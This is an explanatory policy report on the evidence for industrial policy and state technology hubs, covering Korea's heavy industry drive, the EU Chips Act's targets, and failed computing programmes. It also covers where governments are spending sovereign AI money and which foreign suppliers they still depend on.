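Lane used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in targeted industries with the change in other manufacturing industries over the same years. If output tripled in the targeted industries and rose by half in the others, targeted output would have doubled relative to the others (3 ÷ 1.5). The method assumes that without the policy the two groups would have kept developing as they had before. Lane checked this assumption against how the two groups developed before 1973, and also compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad.

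The results are among the most favourable in the field. Output grew over 100 per cent more in the targeted industries than in the others, and output per worker was more than 15 per cent higher. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to become competitive exporters. They stayed ahead after support ended. Some of the export gains appeared only in the 1980s, so they would not have shown up in an evaluation in 1979.

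Other industries that bought more of their inputs from the targeted sectors also grew faster, though suppliers to those sectors gained little. Lane found no sign that the drive took investment away from the rest of manufacturing.

The Korean government probably did not simply pick industries that were about to succeed. Foreign lenders had refused to finance earlier versions of these projects, and in 1969 the World Bank helped block a steel mill because it thought Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The Bank has since changed its mind about industrial policy and now says its position of 30 years ago "has not aged well", according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University.

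Lane does not estimate what the drive cost or whether it made the whole economy better off. Two other studies, summarised in NBER's *South Korea’s Industrial Policy* (2021), come closer to an answer and partly disagree. Choi and Levchenko followed individual firms and found that those with subsidised credit were still larger 30 years after the subsidies ended. Using a model, they estimate that national welfare rose by 22 to 31 per cent, provided that early production lowered later costs.

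Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, also found faster growth, but the targeted industries and regions as a whole became no more productive than others. Although individual plants improved, too much of the money and labour went to the less productive ones, possibly because the government favoured large family-owned conglomerates.

In a hypothetical example, two plants have equal workforces, and one produces 1 unit per worker and the other 2, for an average of 1.5. Both then improve by 10 per cent, but if the weaker plant's share of the workers rises from 50 to 64 per cent, the average stays at about 1.5. Kim and colleagues estimate that average productivity in the targeted industries and regions would have been 40 per cent higher in 1980 if this problem had not worsened.

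### Do subsidised places become hubs?

Korea's drive shows that a government can build industries. Hub programmes try to build them in particular places, and much of the best evidence on that comes from wars and the space race. Juhász and colleagues describe a study by Gross and Sampat, which found that American research spending during the Second World War affected where Americans invented things for decades afterwards. But the entire long-run effect came from the 5 per cent of clusters that had been most innovative in 1930. The Apollo programme raised manufacturing value added in the places that received its contracts, both during the programme and later. NASA, too, mostly spent its money where firms already specialised in space technology.

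The Soviet Union's research towns are an important exception. Some began as sparsely populated areas, and many still have higher innovation, productivity and wages. But the Soviet government could post graduates to a new town, which most countries that want a hub cannot do.

In Europe, economists have mainly studied investment subsidies for poorer regions. EU officials set the rules for which British areas qualified, so an area could gain or lose eligibility for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. Criscuolo and colleagues used these changes to show that the subsidies created jobs and reduced unemployment. The effect came only from small firms, and productivity did not rise. A similar Italian scheme raised employment by 17 per cent over six years.

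A much longer Italian programme, which tried to industrialise the south over several decades, did create lasting clusters of firms and workers. The clusters grew after the funding ended, because skilled manufacturing had created demand for business services nearby. The successful areas were probably among the more promising parts of the south to begin with.

Japan's Technopolis programme of the 1980s tried to spread high-tech manufacturing beyond the big cities by letting companies write off new investment faster. Investment and jobs in the chosen areas increased. But among companies with plants inside and outside those areas, employment responded more than six times as strongly at the outside plants. The tax break seems to have helped the companies grow mostly in places the government had not meant to support.

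Industrial parks have also had some success in poorer countries. In ten African economies, they moved workers out of farming and raised household consumption and schooling, according to the World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* (2026). A government can sometimes recover the cost of a park quickly by selling units to the companies that move in.

Few of these programmes were research hubs like Singapore's Biopolis, and the European and Japanese results are mostly about jobs, not inventions. The OECD called systematic evidence on industrial policy "relatively scarce" in an older report covering cluster policies and public risk capital. A government planning a science park therefore has better evidence that it can attract employers than that it can produce new technology.

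### Chinese subsidies and state investment funds

China's subsidies have increased research spending more clearly than productivity. CSIS describes a study by Branstetter and Li of 1,120 listed companies that reported support under Made in China 2025, the government's plan for advanced manufacturing. Between 2015 and 2018 these companies spent more on research relative to their sales, but they did not obtain more patents, become more productive or earn higher profits.

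Three years is a short time for research to pay off, and some of Korea's gains took more than a decade. But the results from an earlier period look no better. Among companies on the Shenzhen stock exchange from 2007 to 2018, those with subsidies tended to have more employees but lower productivity. This second result is a correlation, so it has the problem Juhász and colleagues identified, because officials may have been supporting weak companies to protect jobs.

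Electric cars are a more encouraging case. Subsidies to buyers accounted for more than half of China's electric car sales from 2015 to 2018. The government later tied the subsidies to technical standards for cars and batteries, then reduced them while competition grew. Hydrogen fuel cell cars were eligible for the same kinds of subsidy but failed.

China has also tried state venture capital. By 2021, its central and local governments had created more than 1,800 "guidance funds" to buy shares in companies in strategic industries, with a combined target of $1.52 trillion. Wei, Ang and Jia found that only 26 per cent of the funds had reached their target size and only about a third had made any investments. The funds could not find enough good private partners or companies to invest in, and their leaders changed often. These figures don't measure how the companies performed, but they show that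 an announced fund may not lead to any investment.

### Do the gains cover the costs?

Most sceptics accept that some programmes work. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that successes will come with plenty of failures, so a policy's value depends on what the failures cost. The World Bank notes that most recent studies do not calculate this.

Economists who compare benefits with costs get very different results. The benefits of Embrapa, Brazil's public agricultural research company, were 17 times its costs. By contrast, an American tariff of over 70 per cent on tinplate, introduced in 1890, created a domestic industry within ten years, but oil companies, food canners and roofers lost more from the higher prices than tinplate makers gained. Iron was becoming cheaper anyway, so the industry would have appeared about ten years later without the tariff.

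Failed programmes can also be hard to stop. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cites American support for ethanol and clean coal, where politicians responded to years of failure with more money or protection. Cato is a known opponent of such programmes and hand-picked these examples, but Juhász and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with Solyndra, which the government kept supporting long after it was clear the company would not survive. They argue that a government does not need every project to succeed if it can stop supporting the ones that fail. At the development foundation Fundación Chile, four successful projects, including salmon farming, reportedly paid for all the others.

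Success in one country may also depend on what other countries do. Baquie, Huang and colleagues, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that subsidies helped a targeted industry less when geopolitical rivals subsidised the same one. State programmes may therefore do less well than past results suggest when every large economy is trying to promote the same technology at once.

### Which features go with success?

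The broadest comparison, by Baquie and colleagues, covers firms in 38 countries from 2011 to 2018. A year after a new subsidy, value added had risen by 2 per cent at younger firms in the targeted industry and by 0.5 per cent at older ones. The gains then faded and sometimes turned into losses, although the firms kept the extra buildings and equipment. The data do not show which firms received money, and the study counts each policy once whatever its size, so the average could hide the effects of a few large, successful programmes.

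Existing strength is the most common feature of successful programmes. Jakubik and colleagues, also at the IMF, found that industrial policy mainly helped products in which a country was already competitive, which is consistent with the results from the American research clusters and southern Italy. Because strong places might have grown anyway, the better studies compare them with similar places. Korea is the main evidence against treating existing strength as a requirement.

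Support also seems to work better for industries that supply many others. The IMF economists found this across countries, and Lane found that Korea's steel and machinery helped the industries that used them. Effects were up to four times as large where firms had trouble borrowing or faced little competition, which is consistent with subsidies working by correcting market failures. However, these are patterns across industries, and the IMF economists had no test of them as convincing as Korea's sudden change of policy.

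Evidence from several countries suggests that state support works better when the companies receiving it compete with each other. Chinese subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity more in competitive industries, and Hufbauer and Jung reached a similar conclusion about the United States. But having more companies is not enough. China's shipbuilding subsidies did the most harm when they paid new yards to enter the market, because they attracted inefficient ones. Subsidies for investment and production did better because more of the money went to larger, more efficient yards.

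The evidence on export incentives is less consistent. Baquie and colleagues found that these incentives lowered productivity at first but led to gains later, while Jakubik and colleagues say the incentives have little effect on how firms perform.

Capable government probably matters a great deal, but its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else successful countries have in common. Broader reforms are a serious alternative to targeted support. Jakubik and colleagues estimate that better institutions and regulation can raise output in inefficient industries by as much as 10 per cent in the medium term, five times the gain from industrial policy. Unlike a subsidy, these reforms don't require officials to choose an industry, but they can't guarantee that a country will get a particular technology, which is often what its government wants.

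There is less agreement about when to end support. Economists often recommend that it end automatically after three to five years, but the World Bank warns that this can be too early for companies to learn what they need. Its briefing suggests a review every three years and a limit of ten, with extensions only if the industry's unit costs are falling relative to those of unsupported industries. The ten-year limit is based partly on the American tinplate industry, so it is closer to a rule of thumb than a finding.

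## How wrong were the official forecasts?

Governments have missed many of the numerical targets they set for hub strategies, some by a wide margin, but have easily beaten a few. The table shows the share of the promised gain that was delivered for five of these targets, where 100 per cent means the target was met exactly.

| Target | Start | Promised | Reached | Share of promised gain delivered |
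|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's biomedical output | S$6.3bn (2000) | S$12bn by 2005 | S$18bn (2005) | 205% |
| Students at South Korea's Incheon Global Campus | 0 | 10,000 by 2025 | 4,225 (2024) | 42% |
| Foreign students in Singapore | 50,000 (2002) | 150,000 by 2015 | 84,000 (2012) | 34% |
| EU share of world chip revenue | 9.8% (2022) | 20% by 2030 | 11.7% (forecast for 2030) | 19% |
| Singapore's research spending, share of GDP | 1.9% (2010) | 3.5% by 2015 | about 1.9% (2015) | about 0% |

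Some of these rows are less reliable than others. The count of foreign students in Singapore stops three years before the deadline and includes subsidised students, although the target was for students paying full fees. By 2014 the number had fallen to 75,000, which left only 25 per cent of the promised gain. The European row compares a forecast of one quantity with a target for another.

The percentages also depend on how much a government promised, so they show how wrong a forecast was rather than how much a programme achieved. Singapore's 2015 biomedical target was only S$2 billion above its 2006 output. Output rose by 250 per cent of that promised gain, but the increase was less than half of the one between 2000 and 2005.

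### Europe tried twice to raise its share of chipmaking

In 2013 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a strategy to stop the decline in Europe's share of world chip production, then about 10 per cent. The Commission wanted to bring that share closer to Europe's share of the world economy within a decade, which meant doubling the value of Europe's chip output. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) reports that European chipmaking capacity grew by 63 per cent between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share fell because the rest of the world added capacity faster.

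Lack of money was one problem. An industry group advising the Commission estimated that Europe needed €50 billion to €60 billion of public investment, but found only €8.9 billion in EU and national budgets. It hoped that loans from the European Investment Bank would cover most of the rest.

After the pandemic, a chip shortage cut German car production to its 1975 level. The Commission responded in February 2022 with the Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. Its overall goal was for the EU to produce 20 per cent by value of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030.

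The Commission prepared the Act without an impact assessment, a public consultation or a full evaluation of the 2013 strategy. It said the shortage left no time for them. The auditors replied that many of the old strategy's measures had 2020 targets, so work on a new one was already overdue. In a full evaluation, the Commission might have asked why 63 per cent more capacity had not been enough, and whether the same thing would happen again.

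It might also have caught a mistake in the target. The Commission described 20 per cent as a doubling of Europe's share, but the starting figure of 10 per cent was EU-based companies' share of revenue across the whole chip industry, while the target was for production of the most advanced chips. Europe's share of that production was zero in 2020, when only Taiwan and South Korea made 5-nanometre chips and no factory in the EU could make anything below 22 nanometres.

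The Commission also controlled little of the money. The Act was supposed to bring in at least €86 billion, half of it private, but the Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion. Most of the rest depended on national governments and companies, whose investments the Commission had no power to coordinate. It tracked planned factories partly through press releases.

Even €86 billion was probably too little to reach a 20 per cent share of chip production. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, estimated in 2022 that Europe would need to invest €63 billion to keep its share at 8 per cent and €251 billion to raise it to 20 per cent. ASML sells equipment to chip factories, so it had an interest in a high estimate, but even half of €251 billion would be more than the planned spending.

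Chipmakers and national officials told the auditors they saw the 20 per cent target as an aspiration rather than something they would achieve. The auditors called for an urgent "reality check".

The forecast has since worsened. In the newer data used by the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the EU's revenue share was already 11.7 per cent in 2023 and is projected to fall to 11.6 per cent in 2030, so Europe would deliver none of the promised gain.

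Even this share overstates Europe's strength in chipmaking, because it includes the revenue of companies that supply chip factories. When ASML sells a machine to a factory in Taiwan, Europe's share rises. The Commission expects EU firms' share of the equipment market to grow from 27.9 to 33.5 per cent by 2030, and their share of chip sales to fall from 10.1 to 9.6 per cent.

The Act has done better at raising investment. According to the European Commission's evaluation, close to 80 per cent of the planned €43 billion of policy-driven investment appears to have been committed in about 40 per cent of the time available. The Commission therefore predicted the amount of investment fairly well, but was much worse at predicting its effect on Europe's market share.

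The evaluation also cites an estimate that Europe's share would have fallen from 8.5 to 5.9 per cent without the Act. The Commission paid for this estimate, and the starting figure differs from the one in the Commission's newer forecast. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the Act prevented a large loss, although it missed its target completely.

### Why a target for market share is harder than one for output

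A country that wants to double its output has to double its output. A country that wants to double its market share also has to keep up with the growth of the market:

required growth in output = growth of the market × (target share ÷ starting share)

The Commission expected the world chip market to double by 2030, so Europe would have to quadruple its output to raise its share from 10 to 20 per cent. Over eight years, its output would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year, compared with 9 per cent for the market.

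Suppose the world market grows from 100 to 200 and Europe starts with output of 10. In the first row of the table, Europe's output grows by 63 per cent, as it did in the previous decade.

| Europe's final output | Growth in output | Market share | Share of promised gain delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | 63% | 8.2% | −18% |
| 20 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 30 | 200% | 15% | 50% |
| 40 | 300% | 20% | 100% |

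Europe's target was a share of world output, so Europe could triple its own output and still deliver only half of the promised gain if output elsewhere grew fast enough. Singapore's 2005 biomedical target was for output alone, so growth elsewhere could only help.

The chip market is also growing faster than the European Commission expected. It was worth about $555 billion in 2021, and the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites a forecast of $1.6 trillion for 2030. If that forecast is right, the market will nearly triple, and Europe will have to produce almost six times its 2021 output to double its share. Most of the recent growth has come from chips for AI data centres, which Europe hardly makes.

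The Commission's new factories will not come close. It expects EU capacity to rise by 30 per cent between 2023 and 2030, from 1.07 million to 1.39 million wafers a month, leaving Europe with about 8 per cent of world capacity. (Its evaluation gives the increase as 38 per cent, and one passage of the impact assessment treats the 30 per cent as if it had already happened.)

Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official, defended the first Act in Science|Business by pointing out that the world market had doubled and Europe had kept its share. He blamed Europe's likely failure to meet the Act's target on huge investments by other countries. Keeping that share was an achievement. But the Commission proposed the Act partly because of competition from foreign subsidies, so it should have allowed for them when setting the target.

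Market share can still be sensible to measure. If demand for chips in Europe grows faster than output, Europe becomes more dependent on imports even while its factories expand. But a government that sets a market-share target is also forecasting what its competitors will do.

### Intel's factory in Magdeburg

Much of the hope for advanced European chips depended on Intel. In March 2022 the company announced a factory in Magdeburg, Germany, that would make chips at 1.5 nanometres. The planned investment eventually reached about €30 billion, and Germany offered about €10 billion in aid. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025.

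The factory was meant to make chips for other companies, but it had no committed customers for its most advanced chips, and European manufacturers mostly wanted older types. Building was also expensive. In its evaluation, the Commission estimates that a chipmaker has to invest €1.45 in the EU to get what €1 buys in Taiwan. TSMC's plant in Dresden, due to start production in late 2027, is less ambitious but has a clearer market. It will make chips of 12 nanometres and above, which co-owners Bosch, Infineon and NXP need for their own products.

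Officials had reason to doubt Intel's forecasts. Fortune (2025) reports that German officials knew the company was struggling, but that its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, kept assuring them until a few days before the pause that everything was going to plan. A deputy minister in Poland, where Intel planned a related plant, said the company's financial problems were "common knowledge". When Polish officials raised these problems, they were told that the investment might help Intel recover.

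Gelsinger's successor, Lip-Bu Tan, said Intel had "invested too much, too soon – without adequate demand", according to Brussels Signal's *Intel cancels multi-billion euro chip factory in Germany* (2025). In ZEW's *Intel’s Plans Cancelled Just in Time*, the economist Irene Bertschek acknowledged that the factory could have made Germany less dependent on the United States and China, but thought Intel was not competitive enough to achieve this.

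One company's decision could do this much damage because so few projects counted towards the target. The European Court of Auditors found that only two of the 29 current and possible investments the Commission was tracking would make chips below 5 nanometres, and the chipmaker behind both had already put them on hold.

### What will the next Chips Act promise?

The Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, in June 2026, this time with an impact assessment. The old law had put too much emphasis on giant factories and not enough on chip design, packaging and industrial demand, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The new one would use public purchasing and new data centres to create demand for European chips, and would let the EU fund large cross-border projects directly. The Commission hopes for €120 billion of public and private investment, according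 to van Gerven's *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (2026).

These changes address two weaknesses, the lack of customers and the Commission's lack of control over the money. But the proposal still refers to the 2030 target, while its highest-priority project, an advanced factory, might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Even on schedule, that factory will contribute almost nothing by the deadline. The European Parliament's industry committee is now considering the proposal, and the EU institutions aim to adopt it by mid-2027.

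### Three bets on the wrong kind of computer

A forecast can also be wrong about which technology will matter, and Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best-known example. In 1982 the industry ministry, MITI, began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, converse and translate between languages. The computers would use logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. The researchers planned to run these programs on many processors at once, at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second.

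Japan spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) on the project, which built working machines with up to 512 processors and roughly reached the lower end of its target speed range. It also trained a generation of computer scientists. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers wanted a specialised machine, and in 1992 MITI gave the software away.

The engineers had delivered much of the hardware they promised, but they wrongly believed that faster logical inference would let computers understand language. Computers can now converse and translate because they learned from enormous amounts of text, using neural networks on chips first developed for video games. In the early 1980s few experts expected much from neural networks, so a more careful official who consulted the leading researchers would probably have heard the same advice.

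Japan's plan alarmed other governments. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which aimed to make British information technology companies more competitive. It had a budget of £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government, and covered software engineering, chips, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction.

The Alvey programme produced useful research and taught companies and universities to work together, but official evaluators found little improvement in the companies' market position. Alvey paid only for early-stage research and left companies to develop products. In 1990 Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a major participant in the programme.

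The United States launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in the same year as Alvey. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it over a decade and promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Under the plan, advances in chips would allow better computers, which would allow machines to see and understand speech, so a delay at one stage could hold up everything after it.

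The vehicle drove itself along a road at walking pace in 1985 and reached about 20 kilometres an hour by 1987, but shadows and changes in light caused it to make errors. DARPA dropped the project before the end of the decade and moved money into high-performance computing. The initiative never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, but it helped develop parallel computers and speech recognition. It also supported research at Carnegie Mellon University in which a neural network learned to steer a van.

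There is no sensible way to calculate what share of the promised gain these programmes delivered. The American initiative probably produced the most useful technology, partly because it funded many competing approaches while Japan concentrated on one. It also cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project. All three programmes were roughly right about what computers would eventually do, but this did not give their governments a reliable way to get there first.

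### Why are forecasts usually too optimistic?

The simplest explanation is optimism bias, people's tendency to expect their own plans to go better than similar past plans did. Planners imagine the steps that lead to success and leave out the delays they can't foresee. The University of New South Wales attracted only half the students it expected in Singapore. It was risking its own money and reputation, so it had little reason to exaggerate deliberately.

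Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, thinks that deliberate distortion also makes forecasts wrong. In a study of 258 transport projects published in 2002, he and his colleagues found that almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45 per cent for railways and 20 per cent for roads. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. If planners were making honest mistakes, they should have learned from some of them, so Flyvbjerg suspects that many understated costs to get their projects approved.

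But honest planners could produce the same pattern. Suppose ten regions each propose a technology park, and their forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low. If the government funds the region that forecasts the most jobs, it will tend to choose one whose forecast was too high. That park will usually create fewer jobs than forecast, even though nobody exaggerated.

Governments also set targets they do not really intend as forecasts. A target of 20 per cent sounds decisive, may persuade companies that Europe is serious, and can help a minister get money from a finance ministry. The politician who announces it often leaves office before the deadline. Singapore's trade minister was vague about the Global Schoolhouse's student target even as he launched the programme.

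An ambitious target can usefully push people to try harder, but it becomes harmful when others plan around it. A university that expects the forecast number of students will hire staff for them, and a regional government that expects a factory may build roads and housing to serve it. Governments would help by publishing both the number they hope to reach and the number they expect.

### Does forecasting from past projects work better?

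Reference class forecasting, Flyvbjerg's remedy, starts from the results of similar projects instead of from the new plan. It works particularly well against optimism bias because forecasters can use how often past projects went wrong without having to predict what will go wrong in the new one. It works less well against deliberate exaggeration. Planners who want a favourable forecast can choose comparison projects that support it, so someone other than the promoter should choose them.

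The evidence that ordinary forecasts are biased is much stronger than the evidence that this method produces accurate ones. In 2004 consultants tried it on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a cost of £320 million, and the consultants concluded that the city should budget about £400 million to keep the risk of an overrun to one in five. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. It followed a somewhat different route, so it is not a fair test of the forecast, but it shows that a forecast can be corrected in the right direction and still be far too low.

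Critics such as the engineering researcher Peter Love object to how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. If a government approves a simple railway and later adds three stations, much of the overrun comes from building a bigger railway rather than from a bad estimate. Flyvbjerg answers that planners know such changes are common and should allow for them. That is reasonable for a budget, but it weakens the claim that the original estimate was dishonest. A larger budget may also encourage contractors to spend it.

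Even a very crude version of the method would have helped the Commission in 2022. Its one close precedent, its own 2013 strategy, had a similar goal and ended with a lower market share. One case isn't enough to estimate a distribution of outcomes, but it was a good reason to expect little or no gain unless the new plan was very different.

### Successes that planners underestimated

Planners sometimes promise too little. In 2020 China's government aimed for electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles to make up about 20 per cent of new vehicle sales by 2025. Their share rose from about 5 per cent in 2020 to more than 25 per cent in 2022 and about 40 per cent in 2024, more than twice the promised gain. This was also a target for market share, but only within China, where the government could influence buyers with subsidies and manufacturers with quotas. The EU cannot influence the world's chip buyers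 in this way.

Outside experts can also be too pessimistic. South Korea built a successful steel industry after the World Bank advised against it. A government that relied only on the record of steel mills in poor countries would probably have given up the idea.

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating difficulties can be useful, because people often underestimate their ability to solve problems too. A planner who knew all the difficulties in advance might reject a project that would have succeeded. Flyvbjerg tested this idea on 2,062 projects and found that unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in only about one in five. Hirschman's defenders object that comparing costs and benefits with the original estimates misses much of what people learn along the way. The dispute matters much more for research programmes, where training and unplanned discoveries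 may be most of the benefit, than for a factory built to produce a known number of chips.

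## What are governments buying with sovereign AI money, and from whom?

Most government AI projects are data centres or supercomputers, usually with American chips. A smaller number pay for language models, many of which start from a model published by a foreign company. Few national AI programmes have run long enough to compare their results with their targets.

Governments want several things from sovereign AI projects, and a data center full of foreign chips serves some of those aims better than others. For some purposes, it is a poor way to become independent.

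### Why would a country want its own AI?

A foreign government can cut off access to AI with almost no warning. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, an American AI company, from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way round the safeguards on Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

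Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the ban was temporary. But in June, a foreign hospital or tax office that relied on Fable 5 could not know how long the ban would last.

García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, use this episode to make what is probably the best case for public spending on computing power. They accept that only the United States and China could come close to controlling the whole AI supply chain, but argue that a country able to move its essential services to its own computers can survive a cut-off while it negotiates, instead of having to take whatever terms it gets. A modest reserve of computing power, which they suggest several countries share, would make dependence reversible without ending it.

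The reserve would have to include a model as well as computers. No national data centre could have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic's customers never had a copy of it.

Some governments worry more about who can read their data than about losing access. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can make American companies hand over data even if it is stored abroad, so they could still obtain data from a Toronto data centre run by an American company. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that the law now troubles American allies too, and that a Canadian government paper warned about the risk in November 2025.

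Language is another common reason for governments to fund sovereign AI. Southeast Asia has more than a thousand languages, but developers have trained the leading models mainly on the world's most widely spoken ones. This is a fairly clear market failure, because a company has little reason to collect text and speech in a language with few paying customers, even if local schools and clinics would benefit. Fixing it is also cheap compared with building a frontier model. Less attractively, governments that censor the internet also want to control what AI models tell their citizens.

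The argument from economic growth is harder to assess. Japan hopes AI will help make up for its shrinking workforce, and Vietnam wants to be among Southeast Asia's top four countries for AI research and applications by 2030. But a country can gain from AI by selling it or by using it. Song and colleagues argue that most countries have more to gain from using it widely, which requires the best models available, whether domestic or foreign. They want governments to keep some computing power at home for health care and national security, but think people often overstate how much is needed.

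These aims can conflict. Nandlall's *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints* points out that governments use the word "sovereign" for secure supply, legal control and profits for domestic firms, although a project may provide only one of them. A government that buys a "sovereign" cloud region from Microsoft may gain some legal control, but Microsoft keeps the profits and the country still depends on Microsoft's plans.

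### Where is the money going?

The most useful count of these projects is the CNAS index, which lists 185 in its August 2026 update. It leaves out projects without substantial public money. Infrastructure accounts for 59 per cent of the projects, models for 32 per cent and data for 9 per cent. Infrastructure has also grown fastest since mid-2024. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

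Many countries have a sovereign AI project, but few have put much money into one. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent. Most other countries have disclosed no more than a few hundred million dollars. At the lower end, the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for computers that it hopes 300 researchers will share by the third year.

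CNAS warns that these totals mix early plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the original documents often don't separate them. Some budgets probably also cover much more than AI hardware. The index lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 Nvidia chips, or more than $800,000 per chip. The EU expects a data centre with 75,000 to 100,000 chips to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, or about €50,000 per chip. Abu Dhabi is unlikely to have paid 15 times as much for similar equipment, so most of its budget is probably for something else. The UAE is one of the two biggest spenders in the index, so a few entries like this could change the totals substantially.

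The supplier counts are more reliable than the sums of money. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of these projects have an American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

Between April and August 2026, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. Governments may be turning to domestic companies more often, but a project without a foreign partner can still use foreign technology. For example, the index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, the language model from SK Telecom's consortium. SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips, although one of those partners, Rebellions, designs AI chips. The share of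 projects that could do without foreign suppliers is therefore much lower than 37 per cent. CNAS finds it hard to imagine that any computing project outside China will be wholly independent of American technology in the near future.

### What does a national data centre still depend on?

Owning a data centre protects a country from some kinds of pressure more than others. The most important factor is how quickly the country would feel the loss of each supplier. The table's last column gives a rough judgement of this for a country without a stockpile.

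| Layer | Common suppliers | If the supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | Existing chips keep working, but the country cannot replace them or add more |
| Servers and networks | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo, Cisco | Repairs become harder as spare parts run out |
| Cloud software | Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft | Updates and support end, and some services may stop at once |
| Closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Access ends immediately |
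| Open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba | Downloaded copies keep working, but new versions stop |
| Export licences | US government | New shipments of advanced chips stop |

Chips are the most visible dependence, but losing the supply would take the longest to cause harm. A country that could no longer buy from Nvidia could run its existing chips for several years, though they would fall further behind each year. Access to a rented closed model could end within hours.

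Cloud software gets less attention than chips but may be a more urgent problem. It controls which job runs on which machine, who can see the data and what happens when something fails. Nandlall argues that governments have spent heavily on hardware and neglected this software, and that working together on open standards for it would cost countries much less than building chip factories. Open standards would also make it easier to move work from one supplier's machines to another's.

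Europe's LUMI-AI supercomputer shows how far a government can reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Bull, a company owned by the French state, will build the €388 million machine in Finland with European cooling and interconnect, the equipment that passes data between chips. But the chips come from AMD, an American company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). European firms will get a good part of the work and experience, but the US government could still stop Europe from buying another machine like it.

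Export licences give the supplier's government influence even before anything goes wrong. Song and colleagues describe how the UAE obtained American chips by accepting US export controls and limits on its work with Chinese partners. The UAE may well have thought this worthwhile, but it gave up some of its freedom to choose partners, which sovereign AI was supposed to provide.

Electricity is the one large input that many of these countries control themselves. France announced €109 billion of AI infrastructure commitments in 2025, and Nandlall says the treasury contributed almost none of it. France offered investors reliable nuclear power and land next to old power stations. In its own assessment, the British government names grid connections as the biggest obstacle to its planned "AI Growth Zones", where data centres are supposed to get quicker planning approval and power. Chatham House thinks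 energy may give middle-sized powers more leverage than any other part of the AI supply chain. But the profits may still go to the foreign companies that own the data centres.

A country also learns less from buying equipment than from making it. Taiwan's engineers learned to run a foreign company's chip production process, while a country that buys finished Nvidia servers mostly learns to operate them.

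### Europe's gigafactories

The EU has two programmes for AI computing. The older one, "AI factories", adds AI computers and advisers to Europe's public supercomputers and offers small companies free help. It covers 19 factories in 16 countries, with an investment of €2.6 billion, according to a presentation by EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. Some factories are still being planned. The supercomputers are further along, and Germany's JUPITER is among the ten most powerful in the world.

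Official accounts sometimes list planned machines as finished. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) listed the French supercomputer Alice Recoque as "already deployed". EuroHPC JU's November update, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), says the machine will arrive in 2027.

The newer programme would pay for up to seven "gigafactories", much larger data centres that could train frontier models. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power. Other countries are building too, so Europe's share of the world total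 could still fall, as its share of chipmaking did.

The advertised investment is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which EU countries have to at least match. Another €4 billion of EU money, also to be matched by EU countries, depends on a post-2027 budget that the EU has not yet adopted. Private investors are supposed to provide the remaining €20 billion.

The EU will promise to buy computing time at a site instead of paying for its construction. It can promise up to 17 per cent of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must promise at least as much. For equipment worth €2 billion, the EU could promise up to €340 million, and national governments would have to at least match it. The operator would raise the money to build the site and find other customers for the rest of its capacity.

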